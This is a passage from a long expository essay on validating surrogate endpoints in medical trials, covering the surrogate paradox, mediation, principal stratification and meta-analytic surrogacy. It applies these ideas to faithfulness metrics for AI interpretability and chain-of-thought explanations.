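The treatment raises S by 1 on average, and each unit of S raises Y by 1 on average. But the treatment leaves Y unchanged in the first type and lowers it by 2 in the second, so its average effect on Y is −1. The treatment is harmful even though it affects Y only through S.

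Averages can hide harm to individuals even when the paradox is absent. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin et al., 2017) constructs a population in which S passes Prentice's fourth condition, the treatment worsens nobody's S, and a higher S worsens nobody's Y. The treatment turns a bad outcome into a good one for 26.5% of people and a good outcome into a bad one for 23.5%, so the average shows only a gain of 3 percentage points. The paper cites warfarin as a medical parallel, since it prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but causes dangerous bleeding in some of them.

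### Why adjusting for S can mislead

The direct-effect example and the confounding example produce identical data if nobody measures general health. In both, the treatment raises S by 2 and lowers Y by 1, and within each group Y rises by 1 for each unit of S, so the effect of the treatment adjusted for S is −3 and the proportion explained is −2. But the direct effect is −3 in one example and zero in the other, and we could not tell from these data which is true, even with an unlimited number of patients.

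Adjusting for S goes wrong in the confounding example because it undoes the balance in health that randomisation created. If a treated patient and a control both have S = 10, the drug added 2 units to the treated patient's score. Without the drug that patient would have had 8, and so must be in worse health than the control. Adjusting for S therefore compares less healthy treated patients with healthier controls, and the analyst mistakes the difference in health for a direct effect of the drug. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that conditioning on the surrogate in a statistical model is not equivalent to controlling it by experiment.

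The same error can make a variable S that has no effect on the outcome Y look like a perfect surrogate. Suppose each unit of general health raises both S and Y by 1, and a drug raises S by 2 and, by an unrelated route, raises Y by 2. Treated patients and controls with the same S then have the same Y. All four of Prentice's conditions hold, and the proportion explained is exactly 1. S correctly predicts this drug's effect on Y. But a second drug that raised S by 2 and did nothing else would have no effect on Y, much as dalcetrapib raised HDL without preventing heart attacks.

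Researchers typically validate a surrogate on well-known treatments and then apply it to a new one, which assumes that the relationships between T, S and Y stay the same. Buyse and Molenberghs warn about this kind of reuse and consider the assumption most doubtful when the new treatment works by a substantially different biological mechanism.

### Mediation and principal stratification

Two families of methods are meant to replace adjustment with explicit statements about cause and effect. Both start from potential outcomes, the results a patient would have under each treatment, including the one the patient did not receive.

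The mediation approach splits the total effect into direct and indirect parts. To define them, researchers imagine setting T and S separately. For instance, they ask what a patient's Y would be if the patient took the drug while S stayed at the value it would have had without the drug. This is a strange question for some surrogates, because no doctor can set a patient's HDL to a chosen value without using a treatment that may have other effects. (An interpretability metric is stranger still, since a score computed from an explanation may not influence anything.)

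To estimate the two parts, researchers must also assume that they have measured every important common cause of S and Y. Randomising T does not guarantee this, because nobody randomised S.

Principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, requires us to imagine changing only the treatment. Every patient has two potential values of S, one with the treatment and one without. *Informed decision-making* describes grouping patients with the same pair of values and comparing treated patients with controls within each group. Unlike the observed S, the pair does not depend on which treatment a patient received, so treated patients and controls with the same pair are comparable. Unmeasured causes of S and Y therefore do not distort this comparison the way they distort adjustment.

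Frangakis and Rubin required a good surrogate to have causal necessity, which means that the treatment has no effect on Y in patients whose S would be the same with or without it. Ma and colleagues note that a surrogate can meet Prentice's fourth condition without having this property. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens extended the idea by measuring how well a treatment's effects on S predict its effects on Y.

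Nobody can tell which group a patient belongs to, because only one of the two values is observed for each patient. Suppose S is good in 40% of controls and 60% of treated patients. Perhaps 40% of patients would have a good value either way and the treatment helped another 20%. Or perhaps the treatment improved S in 60% of patients and worsened it in the other 40%. Both explanations fit the data exactly. Assuming that the treatment never worsens S would rule out the second, but the trial can't confirm that assumption.

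*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also defines a good surrogate by effects in individuals, and the same information is missing. The method considers a range of links between patients' treated and untreated outcomes that are compatible with the trial, and scores the surrogate by the worst case. The score shrinks towards zero when the data can't rule out that the effects on S and Y point in opposite directions. This caution weakens prediction when the surrogate is in fact good.

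Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the treatment's effect travels through S. They use principal stratification to assess whether the patients whose S responds are the ones whose Y responds, which could be true even if S causes nothing. Principal stratification is closer to what they need for choosing a surrogate, but its results depend more heavily on things nobody can observe.

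Neither approach rules out the surrogate paradox. Causal necessity restricts the treatment's effect only in patients whose S stays the same, so a treatment could improve S in everyone else and still harm all of them. The ideal in the mediation approach is a "strong surrogate", through which the whole effect of the treatment passes. The example with two types of patient meets this ideal and still produces the paradox.

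### When S gets the direction right

Buyse and colleagues advise that a surrogate S should ideally lie on the causal pathway from the treatment to the true endpoint Y. Full mediation, where the treatment affects Y only through S, guarantees that any change the treatment causes in a person's Y is an improvement if the treatment lowers nobody's S and a higher S makes nobody's Y worse. These two conditions are strong claims about every individual, and they would need support from biology because a trial observes each patient under only one treatment.

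If researchers care only about the average effect, they can use weaker conditions. Ma and colleagues describe a set from earlier work by Wu and colleagues that needs no assumption about what causes what. In a randomised trial, the treatment does not lower average Y if:

- the treatment shifts the whole distribution of S upwards, and not just its average
- in at least one of the two groups, average Y never falls as S rises
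- at every value of S, treated patients have an average Y at least as high as controls.

Suppose the second condition holds among controls, so that their Y never falls as S rises. If we replace the controls' values of S with the higher values of the treated group, their average Y can't fall. If we then replace the controls' average Y at each value of S with that of treated patients, the overall average can't fall either, by the third condition. The result is the treated group's average Y, which is therefore at least as high as the controls'. The numerical example with a total effect of −1 fails the third condition, because treated patients score 3 lower than controls with the same S.

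By this standard, mediation is neither necessary nor sufficient. The bystander that looked like a perfect surrogate meets all three conditions for the first drug without affecting Y. The surrogate in the example with two types of patient mediates the entire effect but predicts the wrong direction.

Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that checking the conditions on how Y varies with S requires data on Y, and researchers who have those data can measure the treatment effect directly. In practice, researchers check the conditions in an earlier study and use the surrogate in a later one. The earlier check protects them only if the relationship between S and Y is the same in both studies, which Hsiao and colleagues think unlikely.

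They instead ask how far the relationship would have to shift before the treatment became harmful. They take the curves relating Y to S in the earlier study, generate many slight variations, and calculate the effect on Y that each implies in the later study. The surrogate is a poor basis for a decision if small shifts often imply harm, but researchers can be more confident if only extreme shifts do. They still have to decide how large a shift is plausible, and one earlier study does little to help them because it shows the relationship only once.

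## How does medicine test a surrogate across many trials?

If many randomised trials have measured both the surrogate S and the true endpoint Y, researchers can check across different conditions whether treatments that improve S also improve Y, and by how much. They don't need to know why the two move together.

### Two levels of surrogacy

Buyse and Molenberghs began with a single trial and replaced the proportion explained with two numbers. One is the association between S and Y among patients who received the same treatment. The other is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on Y divided by its effect on S. If a drug raises S by 2 and Y by 1, the relative effect is 0.5, and a drug that raises S by 4 should raise Y by 2. This assumes that the effect on Y is proportional to the effect on S, and a single trial provides only one data point on that relationship. In their example,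 a trial of interferon alfa for vision loss, the relative effect was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 3.15.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, extended both numbers to a series of trials. For each trial i, they fit two equations:

- S = average S among controls + aᵢ × T + the patient's own deviation in S
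- Y = average Y among controls + bᵢ × T + the patient's own deviation in Y

T again stands for the treatment, aᵢ is the treatment's effect on S in trial i, and bᵢ is its effect on Y.

R²indiv measures individual-level surrogacy. It is the squared correlation between patients' deviations in S and their deviations in Y, and a high value helps a doctor judge how a patient is likely to do. R²trial measures trial-level surrogacy. It is the squared correlation between the effects aᵢ and bᵢ across trials, and a high value helps researchers judge a treatment. For example, if three trials have effects on S of 1, 2 and 3 and effects on Y of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, R²trial is 1. If the effects on Y are instead 0.5, 1.5 and 1, R²trial falls to 0.25.

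The 2000 paper applies the method to four trials of two drug combinations in 1,194 women with advanced ovarian cancer. S was the time until the cancer progressed, and Y was survival time. Four trials were too few for the method, so the team split the two largest by treatment centre, which gave 50 units in total. R²trial was 0.94 and R²indiv was 0.89, and the team concluded that time to progression could stand in for survival. They expected this to save only a modest amount of time, because most of the women died within a year of progression.

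Some of those centres had as few as two patients. In such a small group, the healthier patients may happen to get the new treatment, which then appears to improve both S and Y. A link between S and Y in individuals can therefore look like a link between treatment effects. This problem probably doesn't explain the ovarian result. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) reanalysed these trials with a model that estimates both links together and still found an R²trial of 0.98. But all 50 units compared the same two drug combinations, so this is weak evidence about any other treatment.

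### Predicting the result of a new trial

Researchers validate a surrogate so that they can use it in a trial that measures only S. In the simplest method, they fit a straight line to the earlier trials' effects on S and Y, then use it to predict the new trial's effect on Y from its effect on S. They also calculate a prediction interval, a range that should contain the new trial's true effect on Y with, say, 95% confidence.

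The interval has to allow for error in the fitted line and in the new trial's estimate of the effect on S. It also has to allow for the scatter of past trials around the line:

variance around the line = (variance of the effects on Y) × (1 − R²trial)

More patients in the new trial won't reduce this scatter, and it shrinks slowly as R²trial rises. With an R²trial of 0.75, the standard deviation around the line is still half of what it would be if researchers ignored the surrogate.

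For one of the smaller ovarian trials, with 274 patients, Buyse and colleagues used the treatment's effect on time to progression to predict an effect of 0.17 on the logarithm of survival time, close to the observed 0.14. But the prediction had a standard error of 0.13, so it was also compatible with no benefit. The same was true of all eight predictions in the paper, despite an R²trial of 0.94.

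An R²trial is therefore hard to turn into a decision. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical number, the smallest effect on S that predicts a non-zero effect on Y. Suppose past trials give these results, where x is the effect on S and positive numbers are benefits:

- predicted effect on Y = 0.6x − 0.1
- 95% prediction interval = predicted effect ± 0.3

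The lower end of the interval is 0.6x − 0.4, which is above zero only if x is greater than 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. This is the surrogate threshold effect. A treatment with x = 0.5 has a predicted benefit of 0.2, but the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5, so harm remains possible. With x = 1, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8. (Real intervals get wider for effects far from those in past trials, so the calculation is less tidy.)

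A new trial also measures x with error. If it estimates x as 0.8 with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.0, the estimate passes the threshold but the lower end of the interval doesn't, so researchers should not yet count on a benefit.

Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, calculated thresholds for real trials. In advanced colorectal cancer, the surrogate S was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. Across ten trials with 3,089 patients, treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival had a correlation of 0.99. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.86, so only a reduction of at least 14% in the rate of progression or death predicted longer overall survival. In early colorectal cancer, where the surrogate was disease-free survival, a reduction of 7% was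 enough.

The result for advanced cancer depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients, in which the treatment had extremely large benefits on both endpoints. Without that trial, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and the required reduction rose from 14% to 23%. The team found no fault in the trial that would justify leaving it out. They also fitted a second line that gives less weight to outliers. For a drug with a progression hazard ratio of 0.80, the original line predicts a survival hazard ratio of 0.86, while the second predicts 0.94, a smaller benefit.

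### Good at one level, useless at the other

A surrogate can be perfect at either level and useless at the other. In four invented trials, for example, S fully mediates the treatment's effect on Y.

| Trial | Effect on S | Change in Y per unit of S | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| C | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | +2 | −1 | −2 |

Within each trial, S can predict Y perfectly across patients, even though R²trial is zero. If a fifth trial measured only S and found an improvement of 2, Y might have risen by 2 or fallen by 2. Blood pressure could behave like this if some trials enrolled patients in shock, who need higher pressure, and others enrolled patients whose pressure was already too high. A single R²indiv for all patients would be near zero because the opposite slopes would cancel out, so researchers would have to examine the trials separately to notice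 the problem.

Breast cancer is a less extreme case. Some patients take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour, and some of them have no cancer left by the time of the operation, which is called a complete response. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Those who had a complete response had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of those who didn't (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet R²trial was 0.03 (confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so drugs that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more relapses.

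Direct effects and shared causes could both contribute to this gap, as they can within a single trial. Buyse and colleagues think the most important explanation may be that doctors act on the surrogate. They may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer. If that treatment works, the group that started on the weaker drug catches up, and the difference in relapses shrinks even if clearing the tumour protects patients.

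Critics of the analysis pointed out that it had only 12 trials, of very different treatments in a mixture of tumour types. Some argued that the strong link among patients should be enough. But weak trial-level evidence is a reason to be unsure about the surrogate, and it doesn't make the patient-level link evidence about treatments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts complete response as grounds for provisional approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval.

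The reverse case can arise when several trials test one drug at different doses. If each unit of the drug raises S by 2 and, by a separate route, raises Y by 1, then doses of 1, 2 and 3 raise S by 2, 4 and 6 and Y by 1, 2 and 3, so R²trial is 1. If S and Y vary for unrelated reasons among patients on the same dose, R²indiv is 0. S then predicts the drug's average effect exactly, even though it can't predict which of those patients will do well. A noisy test can produce a milder version of this pattern, because random errors obscure the link in individuals but largely average out over a big trial.

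Real examples are hard to find. According to an early analysis, *Progression-free survival (PFS) as a surrogate for overall survival (OS)*, the two endpoints were "poorly correlated" among patients with advanced colorectal cancer, although treatment effects on them had a correlation of 0.99. But the 2008 analysis found a correlation of 0.82 among patients.

Trial-level surrogacy is the relevant property for choosing between treatments. But Buyse and Molenberghs's team required both trial-level and individual-level surrogacy in 2000, and in 2008 Buyse and colleagues still thought an acceptable surrogate probably needs some minimum at each level. The dose example suggests why. Its perfect prediction would fail for a new drug that raised S without using the separate route to Y, and the lack of any link between S and Y among patients would have been a warning.

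### Validity belongs to a disease and a class of treatment

R²trial describes a particular set of trials and can vary widely from one set to another. For progression-free survival, it was 0.98 in the ten older trials in advanced colorectal cancer. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found 0.46, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.68.

Buyse and colleagues link the drop to better treatment after progression. When patients had few treatment options after progression, a delay in progression usually meant a delay in death. Effective later treatments weaken that connection because patients who progress early can still live for a long time. More than half of the newer trials also tested drugs that act differently from standard chemotherapy, which could have changed the relationship. The older figure was also fragile because it depended heavily on one small trial. These data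 can't separate the three explanations.

Progression-free survival has been a worse surrogate in breast cancer. The FDA approved the drug bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed progression, then withdrew the approval after further trials showed no effect on survival. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an overview by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, contrasts this with colorectal cancer, where progression-free survival has predicted survival much better. Doctors who wanted to rely on it in breast cancer would have needed trials in breast cancer. Pooled trials have also failed to support its use as a surrogate in most other advanced solid tumours.

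A surrogate's validity also depends on the treatment. LDL cholesterol is a good surrogate for cardiovascular deaths in trials of statins but seems to predict them less well in trials of fibrates, another class of lipid-lowering drug, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025). Buyse and colleagues describe applying a surrogate to a new treatment as a "leap of faith" that has to rest mainly on biology.

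This makes it hard to decide which trials to include. Researchers who stick to one class of drug may have only a handful of trials with similar effects, and they can't fit a reliable line to points that lie close together. The 2008 colorectal analysis therefore recommends including several treatments that differ in how well they work. But if the relationship between S and Y differs between classes, a single line may not fit any of them. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* describes a model that includes several classes but lets the relationship vary between them. Even so, the prediction for a new class depends on how similar it is to the old ones.

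### The hierarchy of evidence

Regulators decide whether companies may sell a drug. In many countries, a separate agency then carries out a health technology assessment to advise whether the health system should pay for it. Taylor and colleagues describe three levels of evidence that these agencies use for surrogates, with level 1 the strongest:

- Level 3 is biological plausibility. The surrogate lies on the path from the disease to the outcome that matters to patients.
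- Level 2 is an association between the surrogate and that outcome among individuals.
- Level 1 is an association between treatment effects on the surrogate and treatment effects on the outcome, from randomised trials.

Level 1 evidence should come from trials with the same disease, class of treatment, comparison treatment and stage of therapy as the decision being made. Evidence from another drug class may not qualify. By this standard, HDL cholesterol had level 3 and level 2 evidence, but not level 1, when torcetrapib went into its large trial.

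Kidney disease is one of the best examples of level 1 evidence. Kidney failure can take 10 to 20 years to develop, so researchers use the rate at which the kidneys lose filtering capacity as a surrogate. Across 66 trials, R²trial was 0.97 (interval 0.82 to 1.00). The fitted line also passed close to zero, so treatments that didn't slow the loss had little predicted effect on the clinical outcome. However, that outcome usually combined dialysis and transplants with very low filtering capacity or a doubling of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Some of the agreement therefore comes from overlap between the surrogate and the outcome, as it does for disease-free survival in colon cancer.

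Few surrogates have close to 66 trials, and with fewer trials the estimates can be very poor. Sofeu and Rondeau simulated 30 trials with 20 patients each and set the true R²trial to 0.8. Two versions of their method estimated it at 0.25 and 0.37, with intervals that covered most of the range from 0 to 1. The surrogate threshold effect did make the problem obvious, because a treatment would have had to eliminate more than 99% of the risk of the surrogate event to reach it. In the 2000 paper's simulations with ten trials and little variation between them, the standard software failed to fit the full model more than half the time.

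Even a very high estimate may be less certain than it looks. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) reports one calculation that gives an R²trial of 0.999 with an interval from 0.974 to 1.025, although a true value can't exceed 1. A second calculation from the same analysis gives 0.926 with an interval from 0.494 to 1.000. The tutorial describes this second result as too uncertain to support the surrogate.

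Agencies have no agreed minimum for level 1. German and European guidance treats a correlation of at least 0.85 between effects as high, which corresponds to an R²trial of about 0.72. At that value, the standard deviation around the line is 53% of what it would be without the surrogate. The guidance also recommends considering how precise the predictions are, which is sensible because the correlation alone can't show whether a particular drug will help.

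The hierarchy also allows a single large trial to count as level 1 if researchers compare effects across its treatment centres. This adds data points but not treatments. If the drug has a hidden harm that is equally large in every centre, the effects on S and Y can still fall exactly on a line. The harm would shift the whole line downwards, and researchers who used it to predict a different drug's effect on Y would get the wrong answer.

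Many surrogates in use have no level 1 evidence. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17% and 78% of trials have a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Yet a 2024 review cited by the Institute for Progress looked at 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer and found no published analysis of treatment effects across trials for 22 of them. Only three of the other 15 had consistently strong associations.

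The FDA formally accepted bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, after a project that began in 2013 and drew on decades of existing trials. Researchers could still misjudge a future drug if, like fluoride, it made bone denser without preventing fractures.

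## What are the treatment, the trial and the endpoint for an interpretability metric?

To apply medicine's tests to an interpretability metric, researchers have to decide what counts as a treatment, a patient and a trial. The table shows two ways to do this, neither of which is standard practice in interpretability.

| Medicine | Comparing explanation methods | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A new explanation method | A change to the model, such as further training |
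| Control | The old method | The model before the change |
| Trial | Both methods on one model and task | Both versions of the model, with one explanation method and task |
| Patient | One explanation, for example of a single answer | One explanation |
| Surrogate (S) | The metric | The metric |
| True endpoint (Y) | Faithfulness | Faithfulness |
| Population | A class of models | A class of models and of changes to them |

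The first mapping suits researchers choosing between two SAEs or two circuit-finding methods. Suppose they run an old and a new circuit-finding method on a ground-truth model, whose real circuit they know. The new method raises the circuit score (S) by 0.05 and the share of correctly identified connections (Y) by 0.10. This comparison is one trial, and the two gains are its treatment effects. They can repeat it on many ground-truth models to check whether larger gains in S go with larger gains in Y, which is trial-level surrogacy.

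In one way this is easier than medicine, where researchers see each patient under only one treatment. Researchers can run both interpretability methods on the same input and count how many scores the new method improved and how many it made worse. In a ground-truth model they can also see both values of Y, so they can test whether faithfulness stays the same when the score does, which is the "causal necessity" that Frangakis and Rubin required.

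Comparing two circuits on one task is like running a trial with a single patient, because a circuit explains the whole task. Such a trial can't be used to assess individual-level surrogacy. Attribution methods avoid this problem because they explain each input separately, and SAEs avoid it because they have thousands of features. Trials may also be less independent than in medicine. Twenty comparisons on near-copies of one model provide much less evidence than twenty on different models.

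The second mapping suits a developer who wants to know whether increasing a model's size or training it more makes its written reasoning more faithful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They used SAEs to find features active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They then removed these shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Within a model family, the drop was generally larger in larger models, which they interpret as greater faithfulness. However, each model had its own SAE, so some of the difference could come from the SAEs.

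A change to the model can also move a metric for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests several metrics for written reasoning against an external criterion for which model is more faithful, and some rank the less faithful model higher. One group of metrics hides part of the text from the model and measures how much its answer probabilities shift. In a model trained to repair faulty code, one of these scores depended strongly on the model's initial uncertainty about its answer. Training that only made a model more confident could therefore change the score even if faithfulness stayed the same.

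### A score does not cause faithfulness

Unlike cholesterol, which can damage an artery, an interpretability metric's score has no effect of its own. Calculating it from an explanation and a model changes neither of them. The explanation and model determine both the score and how faithful the explanation is, so the score and faithfulness share their causes, like the surrogate and outcome that both depended on a patient's general health.

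So it makes no sense to ask how much of a new method's effect on faithfulness passes through the score. (When circuit researchers speak of mediation, they mean components that carry information from a model's input to its output.) Prentice's fourth condition still applies as a statistical condition: explanations with the same score should be equally faithful on average, whichever method produced them. Suppose circuits with a score of 0.9 have 80% of their connections right if the old method found them and 60% if the new one did. The condition fails, and anyone who relied on the score would overrate the new method.

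Doctors can defend a surrogate by showing that it lies on the causal path from a disease to death. An interpretability metric has no such path, so researchers instead need a logical argument that an explanation could not score well unless its claim about the model were true. To make that argument, they have to know what the explanation claims.

### What does an explanation claim?

Faithfulness is a less clear endpoint than death, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that it is "incompletely specified". Researchers agree that an explanation should describe the model accurately, but a list of important words could mean several things. It could mean that the model needs these words to reach its answer, or that these words are enough to produce it.

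The two claims can favour different explanations. Suppose a model rates how likely a film review is to be positive, and the review is "Brilliant, not boring". Call the three words A, B and C.

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| Brilliant, not boring (A, B, C) | 0.90 |
| Brilliant (A alone) | 0.80 |
| boring (C alone) | 0.30 |
| not boring (without A) | 0.85 |
| Brilliant, not (without C) | 0.80 |

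In one explanation the important word is A, and in another it is C. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure a loss in score, and a good explanation has a low value for the first and a high value for the second.

- sufficiency: 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 for A, and 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 for C
- comprehensiveness: 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 for A, and 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 for C

A does better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Both results are accurate, because "brilliant" is almost enough by itself to produce the model's score, but removing it changes that score little while "not boring" remains as a backup. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the same kind of reversal can occur between each of these metrics and a third, infidelity, which tests whether an attribution's numbers predict how much the model's score will change when the input changes.

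They distinguish three possible reasons for such disagreements. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share an idea but define it precisely in different ways, or measure the same precisely defined quantity with different errors. Better measurement can fix only the last. After rewriting eight published metrics in a common form, Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the second reason fits best. The metrics all compare the model's scores on the original input with its scores on altered inputs, but they differ in which alterations they try, what response they count as favourable and how they combine the results.

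On this view, the right version of faithfulness depends on what the explanation is for. For example, suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise a loan applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. A bank's proposed procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet the applicant could remove 4 points by correcting either of the factors the letter leaves out. The letter is accurate about how the procedure divides the score but is poor guidance on what to fix.

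Researchers who validate a surrogate therefore have to state which version of faithfulness is their endpoint. Similarly, the conclusion of the ACCORD diabetes trial depended on whether researchers looked at non-fatal heart attacks or at deaths.

If an explanation claims only that certain words are enough for the model's answer, sufficiency nearly measures the endpoint itself, leaving little for a surrogate to predict. The test can still go wrong, because "Brilliant, not" is not a normal review and a model may respond strangely to text unlike anything in its training. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) rejects deletion tests partly for this reason. It also points out that nobody can reliably delete one concept inside a network without disturbing others.

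Kumar and Ahuja instead define an explanation as completely faithful if a rule can use it to reproduce the model's output on every input. (They call the rule a "surrogate", which is unrelated to surrogate endpoints.) They require the rule to be simple because a complicated one could compensate for a poor explanation. To check their measure, they replaced the concepts in explanations of image models with random ones, which should make the explanations less faithful. Their measure passed this check, while earlier measures that rebuild the model's output failed it. Their definition still covers only the model's outputs, not how the model produces them.

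Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that faithfulness, or how well an explanation fits a model, is already well defined, at least for explanations of the model's internal mechanism, because neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. This doesn't directly contradict Shanklin and colleagues, who limit their conclusion to attributions and selected words. A claim that a particular component copies a name from one place to another is much more specific than a list of words, so less depends on its intended use. Even a well-defined endpoint, though, can be impossible to measure in a large model.

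### Can a metric pick the more faithful explanation?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a direct test of metrics that they called diagnosticity. Given two explanations, one more faithful than the other, it is the probability that the metric prefers the more faithful one:

diagnosticity = P(metric prefers u over v, given that u is more faithful than v)

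A metric that chose at random and never produced ties would be right on 50% of pairs. Pairs in which researchers know the right answer are hard to find. Chan and colleagues used random numbers as the unfaithful explanation and the output of a real attribution method as the faithful one. They tested six metrics on two types of text classifier. For the larger one, comprehensiveness identified the real explanation in 77% of pairs and sufficiency in 74%. A cruder metric, which checks only whether deleting the top word changes the model's decision, did so in only 8%. Deleting one word rarely changes the decision, so most pairs were ties, which counted as failures.

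A metric that can tell a real method from random numbers has passed an easy test, and it may still be useless for choosing between two good methods. The test also favours metrics that rely on deletion, because one of the real methods scores each word by how much the model's confidence falls when that word is deleted. Metrics can disagree about real methods too. For one film review, a metric based on how many words must be removed before the decision changes ranked an explanation best of four, while sufficiency ranked it worst.

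In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found a better source of pairs. They gave a model false facts, mostly through its prompt, to create two versions that should reach the same answer for different reasons. For example, they told one version that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, although it is equally fluent for both.

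They tested seven metrics for written explanations, including Lanham and colleagues' four ways of tampering with a model's reasoning, on four tasks and two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. No metric beat 50% on every task and model. Paraphrasing the reasoning was the most reliable test, doing significantly better than chance in five of the eight combinations of task and model. No metric did significantly better than chance on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

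Some metrics worked well on one model and badly on the other. On the fact-checking task, replacing the reasoning with filler text picked out the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model but only 28% for the other. A researcher who had validated this test on the first model would have done better on the second by reversing the results. Across versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, diagnosticity rose with model size for some combinations of metric and task and fell for others.

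These results depend on whether the false facts changed how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether each version assigned a higher probability to the explanation that was supposed to be faithful to it. The versions nearly always did so on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a task about analogies, so failures on the analogy task may not come from the metrics. Recording the filler test as only a pass or a fail also reduced its diagnosticity on fact-checking from 82% to under 1%, because the strict comparison again counted ties as failures.

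Under the first mapping, diagnosticity measures whether a metric gets the direction of a treatment effect right. It ignores the size of the effect, so a high value can't show whether a 0.05 gain in the metric is worth having. Chan and colleagues also tested essentially one treatment, replacing random numbers with a real method, over thousands of items. This is more like one large trial than the series of different trials that medicine requires.

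### How much do the tests disagree?

If several tests measured the same thing, they should mostly agree on which explanations are faithful. They often don't.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) applied two tests to explanations that four language models wrote for their answers. The first averages three checks, such as whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support a different answer. The second makes a small edit to the explanation so that it supports another answer, and passes the original explanation if the model switches to that answer. The two tests gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations.

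That figure is hard to interpret because the team set the first test's pass mark so that only the top quarter of explanations in each dataset passed. If the second test passed three quarters, the two tests would disagree on at least half of the explanations, however similar their rankings were. They would also disagree on half if the second test passed half and was unrelated to the first. The result shows that the tests are not interchangeable as used, but not how closely their underlying scores are related.

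*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) provides clearer evidence. Young took 10,276 cases in which a hint had led one of 12 models to change its answer to a wrong one, and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A set of keyword patterns classed 74.4% of the cases as faithful. Combining the patterns with a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%.

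The gap was largest when the hint was someone's opinion, such as a professor's suggestion. The patterns and panel together classed 97% of these cases as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 classed 54%. Only the patterns and panel found the reasoning faithful in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2, which is too lopsided to be random error. The methods probably differ because the patterns and panel mainly look for any mention of the hint, while Claude checks whether the reasoning treats the hint as a reason for the answer. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, this is mostly a difference in what the tests count as faithful.

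The choice between versions of the endpoint can reverse a decision about a treatment. Suppose the treatment is replacing the model OLMo-3.1-32B with Qwen3.5-27B. The share of faithful reasoning rises from 72% to 99% according to the patterns and panel, but falls from 81% to 68% according to Claude Sonnet 4.

Tests of a model's internals can also give different results. Wang and colleagues measured how far the answer's probability fell when they removed shared features. They compared this measure with simpler scores for how much the features overlap. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to have an above-average fall. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, which is some evidence that their measure reflects real influence on the answer. But the measure is still a metric, and its weak relationship with overlap doesn't establish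 how well it tracks faithfulness.

Agreement between tests would not show that they measure faithfulness either, since several tests can share a flaw. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes existing tests of written reasoning as proxies for which no "gold metric" exists, and measures only how far they agree.

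### Usefulness as the endpoint

Some researchers respond by choosing an endpoint they can observe. They judge an explanation method by whether it helps someone with a task, such as finding a flaw in a model or correcting its behaviour.

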